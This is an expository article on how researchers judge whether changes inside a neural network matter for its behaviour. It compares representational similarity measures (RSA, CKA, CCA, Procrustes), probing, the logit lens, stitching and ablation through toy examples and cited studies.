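# Judging whether a change inside a neural network matters for its behaviour: representational similarity analysis, probing and ablation

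## What it means for an internal change to matter

Training changes how a neural network encodes its inputs, and only some of those changes affect what the network does. Researchers have three kinds of methods to tell which ones do. Representational similarity analysis compares the geometry of a network's internal activity before and after training. Probing tests what a simple classifier can recover from that activity. Ablation disables or reverses part of the network and measures how well the network then performs.

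Developers face this problem whenever they update a model. An update meant to improve a chatbot's medical knowledge may also make the chatbot less likely to send people to hospital, and someone then has to work out which of the many internal differences between the two versions is responsible. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that this is becoming a legal matter, because they read the EU AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to produce evidence of what a substantial modification changed.

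### Layers, activations and checkpoints

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron.

A toy network takes one of four inputs, the pairs (u, v) in which u and v are each +1 or −1, and its task is to output v. Its only hidden layer maps the input to the hidden state (10u, v), and the last step outputs the sign of the second coordinate.

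| Input (u, v) | Hidden state (10u, v) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (10, 1) | +1 |
| (+1, −1) | (10, −1) | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | (−10, 1) | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | (−10, −1) | −1 |

The network is right on all four inputs. Most of the size of its hidden state comes from u, which isn't needed for the task.

The middle column of the table is a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, which is how Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define a network's representation at a layer in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. A different set of inputs would give a different matrix. In a real language model the matrices are large. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a model with 40 layers and 4,096 units per layer, where a text of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) produces about 42 million activations. That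 is too many to store for every text, so they compute their measurements as the model produces the activations. For some measurements they average over the tokens, which leaves one row per text.

Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The activations at layer 20 are therefore the sum of the original input encoding and the outputs of all 20 layers. When two models are compared, a difference that arises in layer 3 can still be present in layer 20, even if no later computation depends on it.

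The readout is the part of the network that comes after the layer under study and turns that layer's representation into an output. In the toy network, it is the single step that takes the sign. For a middle layer of a 40-layer model, it is all the layers above plus the final output step.

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a narrower task or dataset, and it can be brief. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on as few as 60 question-and-answer examples in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. The base checkpoint is the copy from before the change, and the changed checkpoint is the one from after it. A representational change is any difference between the matrices that the two checkpoints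 produce at the same layer from the same inputs.

### Behaviour as something measured

Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behaviour as any property of a model or its outputs that can be expressed as a number, such as accuracy on a test or the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. A behavioural shift is a change in that number larger than a threshold stated in advance. Their example is a medical chatbot that should tell users with urgent symptoms to seek help at once. The original model does so 85% of the time, a fine-tuned version 90%, and a version with a further change to its prompting 20%. With a threshold of ten percentage points, the rise from 85% to 90% does not count as a shift, but the fall from 90% to 20% counts as a large one.

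Ciaperoni and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice and tested it on 93 descriptions of urgent cases. The base model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of them. The fine-tuned model did so less often, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 8.6 to 29.0 points. They treat this as a shift beyond their ten-point threshold, which is reasonable, although the low end of the interval is below ten points. For a comparison model, fine-tuned on correct advice, the interval ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3. That range includes both no change and a rise well over the threshold, so 93 prompts are too few to tell whether this model's behaviour shifted by more than ten points.

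The conclusion also depends on which inputs are tested. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models may agree closely on a test set only because its items are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences. A claim that behaviour is unchanged therefore applies only to the inputs tested, the measure used and the threshold chosen.

### Three questions and the tool for each

Suppose a model's behaviour has shifted, or a developer fears it might. Someone with access to checkpoints from before and after the change can ask whether the representation has changed, what information can be read from it, and what the output depends on. People easily confuse these questions, because "the model has lost its grasp of grammar" could be an answer to any of them.

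Researchers use representational similarity analysis and related methods to test whether a representation has changed. These methods need no labels and no theory of what the layer encodes, only the two matrices being compared. Researchers use probes to find out what information a representation contains. They pick a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and test whether a small classifier can predict it from the activations. To learn what the output depends on, they have to interfere with the network and observe the output, and the general name for this is ablation.

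Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, used representational similarity analysis, probing and ablation on BERT, an early transformer from Google. The similarity analysis gave them a broad picture of where the activations had changed. They noted that it could not by itself show whether those changes mattered for the model's behaviour, so they used ablations to test this.

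Six years later the advice is much the same. Barez and colleagues say that probing tests what information is decodable, and that claims about what produces a behaviour need methods that establish causes. Ciaperoni and colleagues warn that a similarity score can miss a small change that is critical for behaviour, and that a successful probe does not imply that the model uses the information the probe found. They rate interventions as the strongest evidence about mechanism. Barez and colleagues caution, however, that an intervention experiment may identify one computation behind a behaviour and miss several others.

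### A vital layer whose change was not needed

The behavioural importance of a component of the finished network, such as a layer, is how much the measured behaviour depends on it. The change that training made to that component has its own behavioural importance, which can be completely different.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained a small network with three hidden layers of 256 units to classify handwritten digits. They then replaced the weights of one layer at a time with new random numbers. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing whichever layer they chose. They also tried resetting each layer to the random weights it had before training. The network was very sensitive to this change in the first layer, but tolerated it in any other single layer.

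So the finished network needs each of its upper layers, since scrambling any one of them ruins it, but not the changes that training made to that layer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a network is large for its task, the bottom layer is enough to fit the data and the layers above act as random projections. The bottom layer would then have adapted to those particular random weights, which would explain why the network works with them but not with new ones. How far a layer's weights moved during training had no obvious link with how well the network tolerated the reset.

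Layers that tolerate being reset one at a time may not tolerate being reset together. In ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier, resetting all the tolerant layers at once gave poor results, though the network performed much better when Zhang and colleagues chose a different grouping and reset about half the layers. They also trained such classifiers from the start on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with most of the blocks of layers either fixed at their initial random weights or removed. The full 152-layer network had an error rate of 31.74%, compared with 35.75% when the blocks were present but untrained and 41.50% when they were removed. Including and training the blocks therefore reduced the error by nearly ten points, of which training accounted for about four. In the 50-layer version, untrained blocks were worse than none, with an error of 44.36% against 41.50%.

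Fine-tuning can make large parameter changes that reduce a model's accuracy. Ye and colleagues ranked the parameters of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B by how much they had changed, then restored the most-changed ones to their base values. In the models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples, restoring the top 20% of parameters undid about 92% of the total change and raised accuracy on factual questions for all five training sets, in one case from 44.96% to 54.81%. Because the parameters were restored rather than deleted, the result shows the effect of the changes but not how much the model needs the parameters themselves. In one of the models fine-tuned on 240 examples, the same 20% restoration lowered accuracy by more than seven points, and restoring 60% reduced accuracy to below 4% in every case.

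Another way to test a change is to move it between checkpoints. Zhao and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-13B, an open language model, and scored the hybrids on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Exchanging the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001 and exchanging the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, while exchanging a middle block raised it by 0.003. They see a pattern in these numbers and report that it recurs across models and datasets, but none of the three differences would count as a behavioural shift under a threshold like ten points. Nor do the results show that the model could do without the last fifth of its layers, because the exchange replaced those layers rather than removing them. And if the two checkpoints score about the same on MMLU, exchanging layers between them may reveal little about whether the change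 matters.

Studying only the fine-tuned model can also lead researchers to overlook a change. In the bad-medical-advice experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features a person can try to label. Of the 20 features that fine-tuning shifted most, eight became weaker. None of those eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so anyone who looked only at the most active features would have missed them. One of the weakened features concerned acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures.

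### Three changes to the toy network

Three changes to the toy network distinguish the cases. Change A shrinks the first coordinate of the hidden state from 10u to u. Change B deletes v from the hidden state. Change C leaves the hidden state unchanged but makes the readout read the first coordinate, which carries u, instead of the second.

| Network | Hidden state | Coordinate the readout takes | Output | Accuracy |
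|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (10u, v) | second | v | 100% |
| After change A | (u, v) | second | v | 100% |
| After change B | (10u, 0) | second | the same answer every time | 50% |
| After change C | (10u, v) | first | u | 50% |

Change A has no effect on behaviour, because the readout never used the first coordinate. After change B, the readout receives 0 for every input, so it always gives the same answer. If that answer is +1, it is right for the two inputs in which v is +1. After change C, the network outputs u, which equals v for two of the four inputs.

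Two networks have high representational similarity when they encode the same inputs in the same way, and high functional similarity when they produce the same behaviour. Functional similarity is simpler to measure because outputs have fixed meanings. Hidden units have no fixed meanings and their order is usually arbitrary, so most measures of representational similarity ignore the order. Klabunde and colleagues note that such a measure, if applied to outputs, would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if each were certain of a different class.

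The choice of measure matters even when comparing outputs. The networks after B and C are both 50% accurate, but they give the same answer on only two of the four inputs (those in which u is +1, if B's fixed answer is +1).

Functionally similar networks may have quite different representations, as the base network and the network after change A do. But if two networks behave differently, Klabunde and colleagues reason that their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. Change B follows this rule, while change C is the exception because its hidden states are identical to those of the base network and the whole loss arises in the readout. This exception is common when studying a single layer of a deep network, because a change to the weights of layer 30 is, relative to layer 10, a change to the readout.

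## The case for comparing geometry

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) finds where two checkpoints differ by comparing how each arranges the inputs relative to one another. Researchers call this arrangement the geometry of the representation. Subtracting one activation matrix from the other, layer by layer, would be simpler, but the result would be hard to interpret. Training can change every number in a layer and still leave the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, and the layers above can adjust to the new numbers.

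### From activations to a score

The researcher first chooses a set of inputs, which neuroscientists call stimuli, and runs both checkpoints on all of them, recording the activations at one layer. For each checkpoint, the researcher then calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two rows of activations, which is 1 when the rows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

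The cosines fill a square table with one row and one column per input. Only the triangle above the diagonal is needed, because the other half repeats it and the diagonal compares each input with itself. With 1,000 inputs, the triangle holds 499,500 numbers per checkpoint. The last step is to correlate one checkpoint's numbers with the other's. A correlation near 1 means pairs of inputs that were relatively similar in the base checkpoint are also relatively similar in the changed one.

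The toy network has four inputs, which form six pairs. For the inputs (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), the hidden states are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98.

| | (+1, −1) | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(+1, +1)** | 0.98 | −0.98 | −1 |
| **(+1, −1)** | | −1 | −0.98 |
| **(−1, +1)** | | | 0.98 |

The two pairs of stimuli that share a value of u have a cosine of 0.98, although the network must give the two members of each pair opposite outputs. The two pairs that share a value of v have a cosine of −0.98, although their members need the same output. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe such a table as a record of which distinctions between stimuli a representation makes and which it omits. This representation distinguishes the stimuli almost entirely by their value of u.

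Now suppose training stretches the second coordinate, so that the hidden state becomes (10u, 5v). The six cosines become 0.6, −0.6 and −1, each occurring twice, in the same positions in the list as before. The correlation between the old and new lists is 0.97.

### Where the method came from

The idea grew out of a dispute in the philosophy of mind. Paul Churchland had proposed that a network captures similarity of meaning by giving related concepts nearby patterns of activation. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two networks could be compared in this way only if their dimensions had the same meaning, and deciding whether they did would again require a way to compare meanings. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that two networks represent inputs in the same way if the distances between the activation patterns for different inputs are the same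 in both, even if the networks' dimensions don't match. Correlating the two sets of distances measures how similar the representations are.

They tried this on small networks that learned to sort colour samples into five colours. They encoded the samples in four ways and trained five networks on each encoding. The hidden-layer geometries of networks with the same encoding correlated above 0.87. Across three of the encodings, the geometries of networks with different encodings also correlated above 0.8, even though one of the three correlated at only about 0.6 with the other two at the input. Learning the same task had apparently made the geometries more alike than the inputs were.

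Neuroscientists had a practical version of the same problem. A brain scanner records activity in small volumes of tissue, and nobody knows which unit of a computer model, if any, corresponds to which volume. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities instead of matching units, and gave the method its name. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the original version used correlation across units in place of the cosine and compared the tables by rank correlation, which considers only the order of the values. For the stretched toy network, a rank correlation between the two lists of cosines would be 1 rather than 0.97, because the order of the pairs stayed the same. Two researchers could therefore follow the same four steps with different measures and disagree about whether anything had changed.

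### Three related measures

Machine-learning researchers have since added many other measures, of which centred kernel alignment (CKA), canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and Procrustes distance recur throughout the literature. In the formulas below, X and Y are the activation matrices of the base and changed checkpoints, with each column's mean subtracted. For a matrix M, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped.

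Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Linear CKA is RSA in a slightly different form. XXᵀ is a table of dot products between inputs, and linear CKA is the cosine between that table and YYᵀ when each is written out as one long list. The score runs from 0 to 1.

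CCA looks for a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. That correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, which gives ρ₂, and so on up to p, the number of units in the smaller layer. One common summary is the mean squared correlation,

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / p.

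Procrustes distance is what remains after turning one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

d(X, Y) = the minimum of ‖XR − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections R.

Because it is a distance, 0 means a perfect match and larger values mean a worse one.

### What counts as a change

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to a representation does not change the score. The three measures differ mainly in their invariances, which can be illustrated with three transformations of the toy network's hidden state, (10u, v): a quarter turn gives (−v, 10u), doubling gives (20u, 2v), and stretching gives (10u, 5v), as before.

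| Measure, comparing the base network with: | Quarter turn | Doubling | Stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (cosines, ordinary correlation) | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 20.1 | 8 |

All four measures are invariant to rotation. RSA and linear CKA are also invariant to uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same positive number. Procrustes distance is invariant to scaling only if the researcher first scales both matrices to the same size. CCA is invariant to any invertible linear map, meaning any linear recombination of the units that can be undone, including stretching. CCA therefore registers no change to the toy network in any of the three cases. Procrustes distance is larger for doubling than for stretching, while CKA registers only the stretching.

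RSA's invariances depend on how the researcher compares pairs of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that RSA is not invariant to rotation when it compares inputs by correlation across units. This is because correlation subtracts each input's average activation, and a rotation can change that average.

A researcher who cares about behaviour might, with good reason, want a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps, as CCA does. If such a map recombines the units of one layer, the next layer can undo it by applying the inverse map in its own weights, and the network's output stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues reply that how much activations vary along one direction relative to another carries information. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar directions of large variation, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns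 faster along directions in which the inputs vary more.

They also prove that a measure with CCA's broad invariance gives the same score for almost any pair of representations when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because some linear map can carry one set of points onto the other. Such a measure would be useless for comparing representations from a layer of 4,096 units on 1,000 texts.

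To choose between the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, reasoning that a good measure should pick out the layer in the same position. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% and 10.6% for two versions of CCA.

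Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, ran the same kind of test on other networks. In the image classifier ResNet-18, linear CKA identified the right layer 96.1% of the time and Procrustes distance 19.2%. In a small vision transformer, the figures were 34.8% and 18.3%. CKA's success may therefore depend on the type of network, and most language models are transformers. But matching layers across separately trained networks is harder than comparing a model with its own earlier checkpoint. When Balogh and Jelasity matched a network's layers with themselves, both measures were right every time.

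### What the advocates claim

Geometric comparison needs only two checkpoints and a set of inputs. It requires no labels, no training, and no property or component chosen in advance. Linear CKA takes only a few matrix multiplications per layer, so one run over the inputs can cover the whole network.

The main reason to compare geometry is that it may reveal a change nobody thought to test for. Suppose that fine-tuning on medical advice also alters how a model handles legal questions. A researcher who probes only for medical knowledge will miss this. A comparison over a broad set of prompts could show it as a shift in the similarities among the legal prompts, and the researcher could then check the similarity table for the pairs that had changed.

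Kornblith and colleagues found an unexpected problem by comparing layers with CKA. They made an image classifier deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but going further reduced it. In the deepest version, CKA, which needs no labels, showed that more than half of the network had representations very similar to the last layer's, which suggested that those layers were contributing little. The researchers confirmed this by training a simple classifier on each layer and finding that accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

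There is also evidence that geometry registers differences in training. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) grouped 35 vision models into families by architecture and training method. For each similarity measure, they calculated d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and across families, in units of standard deviation. RSA scored 3.95 and linear CKA 3.91, compared with 2.96 for a Procrustes-based score and 1.55 and 1.02 for two variants of CCA. The best measures could also distinguish models trained on labelled images from models with the same architecture trained on unlabelled images. However, the families reflect how people built the models rather than how the models behave, and Balogh and Jelasity note that similarity scores often do badly in tests against behaviour.

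The method also depends on prior choices more than its advocates sometimes suggest. Someone has to choose the inputs, and if none of them is a legal question, a change in how the model handles legal questions may not appear. The number of inputs matters too. Klabunde and colleagues cite work showing that CKA needs a correction for bias, especially when there are fewer inputs than units.

### Why geometry should say something about function

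In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) use linear decoders to show that a representation's shape is connected to what the network can do with it. A linear decoder predicts a number for each input by taking a weighted sum of the activations. The next layer of a network typically starts with weighted sums too, so it can easily use information that a linear decoder can recover.

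Their argument begins with an arbitrary task, defined by a list z of target numbers, one for each of the n inputs. They fit the best decoder for z to the base representation and another to the changed representation. They measure how far the two decoders agree by multiplying their predictions for each input and adding up the products. They then average this agreement over all tasks, treating the targets as random numbers that are unrelated across inputs.

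The average agreement depends on how the "best" decoder is defined. If the fitting procedure penalises large decoder weights, the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, equals linear CKA. If it penalises large predictions instead, the average is the mean squared correlation from CCA. In the CKA case, a penalty of strength b on the weights gives the predictions XXᵀz/(nb) for a task z. These depend on the geometry of the representation through XXᵀ, the table of similarities between inputs, so decoders for two checkpoints with the same table make the same predictions for every task.

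In the toy network, a decoder for u returns 100u/b, while a decoder for v returns only v/b, because v's coordinate is small and the penalty discourages large weights. In a CKA comparison of the network with itself, agreement about u counts 10,000 times as much as agreement about v, whereas CCA counts both equally. Linear CKA therefore mostly measures agreement about whatever has the most variance in the representation. In the toy network that is u, which the readout never uses.

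Averaging over tasks is a limitation because a model's behaviour depends on particular tasks, and two checkpoints can agree on nearly all random targets but disagree on the one that matters. Harvey and colleagues' framework can measure agreement on a single chosen target just as easily, and they also give a formula for the target on which the decoders agree least. Either provides a more specific test than CKA, although choosing a target requires the researcher to decide in advance what to look for, which CKA does not.

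Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised representations is small, so is the expected difference between their decoders' predictions. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two similarity tables lies in a few dimensions. They measure the number of dimensions with the participation ratio, which is 1 when all the variation lies along a single direction and rises as the variation spreads across more directions.

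Suppose two normalised representations have a squared Procrustes distance of 1, half the maximum of 2. The formula then puts the average squared difference between the decoders' predictions between 0.5 and 1.5 if the participation ratio of the difference is 2, the lowest value possible here, and between 0.01 and 0.03 if the ratio is 100. A small Procrustes distance is therefore good evidence that little has changed for the average linear decoder, but a large one may come from many slight differences that hardly affect any decoder.

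### Usable information and stitching

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, extend the argument beyond linear decoders. Usable information is the amount by which a representation Z improves the prediction of a target Y, when the predictor must come from a stated family V:

I(Z → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

Here H(Y) is the lowest average error, measured as cross-entropy, that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing Z, and H(Y | Z) is the lowest that any of them can achieve when given Z.

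In the toy network, a linear classifier can predict v perfectly from the hidden state, so the usable information about v is one bit. The hidden state also fully determines the product of u and v, but no linear classifier achieves a lower average cross-entropy over the four inputs than a predictor that ignores the hidden state. The usable information about the product is therefore zero for linear classifiers, though it would be one bit for a family of predictors that includes small neural networks. Whether two representations hold the same usable information thus depends on which family of predictors is allowed.

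Almudévar and Ortega measure this between real networks by stitching. They connect the early layers of one network to the readout of another through a small extra layer, the stitcher. They freeze both networks, train only the stitcher, and compare the combined network's accuracy with that of the network that supplied the readout. If the stitched network does as well, the first network's representation contains everything this readout needs, in a form the stitcher can translate.

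Almudévar and Ortega stitch in both directions and take the lower score, because stitching in only one direction can miss a loss of information. A layer's input can always replace its output, since the layer itself does the conversion, but if the layer discards information, nothing can convert the output back into the input.

Their central result is that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. They call two representations similar if maps from the family V can reconstruct each from the other without loss. If such a map turns the changed representation into the base one, any readout that works on the base representation also works on the changed one when the map is applied first. This holds for every task whose answer depends only on the input, provided that composing two maps from V gives another map in V.

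The converse fails because a task may need only part of a representation. A version of the toy network with the hidden state (0, v) would be as accurate as the original, but nothing could reconstruct u from that state.

Almudévar and Ortega checked the result on 58 image classifiers, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. As representational similarity approached 1, the proportion of pairs in which the stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity also kept more than 95%. In the simplest type of network, CKA and RSA closely followed their own measure of how well one representation could reconstruct another, with R² values of 0.937 and 0.912.

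None of these networks was a transformer or a language model, so the evidence for such models is only theoretical. The theorem is about lossless reconstruction. Almudévar and Ortega describe CKA and RSA as empirical proxies for it, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to a CKA of 0.95, where the remaining difference could be what a task depends on.

Stitching scores also need caution, because Balogh and Jelasity found that a stitcher trained for accuracy can exaggerate similarity. They connected layers within a single network and checked whether each layer came out as most similar to itself. This happened only 63.8% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24.2% in a small vision transformer. They attribute this to the stitcher learning to produce activations that yield the right answers but are unlike any the readout normally receives. When they fitted the stitcher to reproduce the original activations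 instead, every layer matched itself. Almudévar and Ortega trained their least restricted stitchers for accuracy, so some of their functionally similar pairs may be less alike than they seem. The logical point does not depend on those pairs, since the toy network with the hidden state (0, v) also demonstrates it.

### The readout a model actually has

The theorem is about what a suitable readout could do with a representation. Almudévar and Ortega say their definition requires only that ideal readouts would give the same predictions, not that any two existing readouts do.

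The quarter turn takes the toy network's hidden state from (10u, v) to (−v, 10u). RSA, CKA and CCA all give a perfect score of 1, and Procrustes distance is 0. A new readout could recover v every time by reversing the sign of the first coordinate. But the network still uses its old readout, which takes the second coordinate. That coordinate now carries u, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

In a deeper model, the outcome depends on the later layers. If fine-tuning rotates the representation at layer 10 and adjusts layer 11 to match, the model behaves as before. Without that adjustment, layer 11 receives its inputs in the wrong coordinates. The similarity score at layer 10 is the same in both cases, and the damage can appear only in what the later layers compute.

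## The case for probing

A similarity score measures how much a representation has changed, but not what information the layer gained or lost. Researchers use probes for that, training each to predict one chosen property, such as whether a request is harmful.

### Training and scoring a probe

The researcher gathers inputs with known labels, runs them through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer. The network's own weights stay frozen, so training the probe cannot alter the representation. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

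ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the list of activations for one input, W and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and g converts the result into a prediction. The researcher scores the probe on inputs kept out of its training, then repeats the procedure with a separate probe for each layer.

Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, probed BERT for word meanings. They sorted words in context into 34 classes, so that "Apple" is an organisation in a sentence about shares and a food in one about juice, and trained one probe per class. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect probe. F1 rose from layer to layer, with the largest gains near the bottom, and levelled off in the top two layers.

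### The old probe and the new probe

A researcher can probe for a change between checkpoints in two ways. The first is to train a probe on the base checkpoint and apply it unaltered to the changed one, which tests whether the property is still there in the same format. The second is to train a new probe on the changed checkpoint's activations, which tests whether the property is still readable in any format this kind of probe can learn.

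In the toy network, a linear probe trained to predict v from the hidden state (10u, v) learns to ignore the first coordinate and take the sign of the second. The table shows the results of applying this old probe, and a new one, to several altered networks.

| Network | Hidden state | Old probe for v | New probe for v | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (10u, v) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
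| Quarter turn, same readout | (−v, 10u) | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Quarter turn, readout adjusted to match | (−v, 10u) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Shift, same readout | (10u, v + 3) | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Change B (v deleted) | (10u, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Change C (readout takes u) | (10u, v) | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The old probe alone cannot distinguish a quarter turn from a deletion, because its accuracy is 50% in both cases, but the new probe can. Neither probe detects change C, which happens entirely in the readout.

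After the shift, the old probe's scores are 4 where v is +1 and 2 where v is −1. It still ranks the inputs correctly, but with its threshold at zero it now labels them all positive. Many researchers therefore report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. The old probe's AUROC after the shift is 1.

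Zhao, Dufter and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, then tested it with both the old probes and newly trained ones. At layer 11, at the top of the network, the old probes' F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.072, while the new probes reached 0.735. Most of the drop therefore came from a change in how BERT encoded the information, and a loss of 0.100 remained after retraining. Fine-tuning on sentiment or paraphrase detection affected the old probes much less, perhaps because those tasks train the model through a single marker token rather than through every word.

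They conclude that the knowledge from pretraining is well preserved. That is a little too strong for the part-of-speech model. A baseline that only averages the context-free vectors of the words in the sentence came within 0.16 of the original BERT at the same layer. A loss of 0.100 would be more than half of that gap, although the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different parts of the data.

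An old probe can also fail because the inputs have changed. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports that frozen probes in randomly initialised networks scored 20.6% to 28.9% on new numbered text, but only 11.1% to 12.2% on the same text without the numbering, although the networks had not changed. A comparison of checkpoints therefore needs the same inputs in the same layout.

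Training new probes on both checkpoints is the usual way to look for gains. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, did this with several sizes of BERT, probing each model for the task they had fine-tuned it on. In one small version, accuracy at classifying questions into 50 types rose from 81.32% to 89.60%. On one task, labelling the function of prepositions, accuracy fell from 86.26% to 85.08%.

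They also counted how many separate clusters the examples formed when each cluster could hold only one label. In the smallest BERT, fine-tuning on parts of speech reduced the count from 3,936 to 20, while probe accuracy rose by less than one point. The probes had two hidden layers and could already classify examples scattered across many clusters, so greatly simplifying the arrangement barely changed their accuracy.

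### Linear, nonlinear and structural probes

The information a probe can recover depends on the probe's form, just as usable information depends on the family of predictors. If training changed the toy network's hidden state to (u, uv), a probe with a hidden layer could still recover v, but a linear probe could not.

Nonlinear probes may find information that a linear probe misses, but a powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes between whether information is present, whether it can be decoded linearly, and how complex a decoder is needed to extract it. A linear probe is usually the better starting point for finding what changed in a model, because if a property becomes harder for a simple probe to read, the way the model represents it has at least changed.

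Some properties are not labels at all. The grammar of a sentence forms a tree, in which the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away despite standing right next to it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such trees in the geometry of word vectors. Their probe learns a matrix B that makes

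‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the tree distance between words i and j,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for the two words. Linking words that are close together under this distance then recovers an approximate tree. They found suitable matrices for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier language model, but not for baseline representations such as context-free word vectors. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion explanation, Hewitt adds that the method establishes only that a model encodes syntax in a form this probe can extract.

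### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no training, because it uses the model's own output head as the probe. A language model ends with a matrix, the unembedding, that converts the last layer's activations into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix early:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U h_ℓ,

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and h_ℓ the activations at layer ℓ. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading A B C A B. The right continuation, C, might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and become the first choice only at the end. Running the lens on two checkpoints could show that a fine-tuned model settles on its answer earlier, or that a once-favoured token now loses out in the last few layers.

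The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one. This is plausible because every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, but it often fails. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a linear map and an offset for each layer that make the layer's prediction match the model's final one as closely as possible.

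The logit lens differs from the tuned lens much as an old probe differs from a new one. If fine-tuning rotates layer 10 and layer 11 compensates, the logit lens at layer 10 may produce nonsense even though the model behaves as before. A tuned lens fitted to the new checkpoint can learn the rotation. However, Barez and colleagues warn that the tuned lens can skip over the intermediate steps of a computation because it is trained to match the final output.

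### Controls for what the probe itself can do

An accuracy of 97% in part-of-speech labelling may not be strong evidence that a layer encodes grammar. Most words usually have one part of speech, so a probe can do well by identifying the word and giving its usual label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports 93.7% accuracy for a probe given only ELMo's context-free word vectors.

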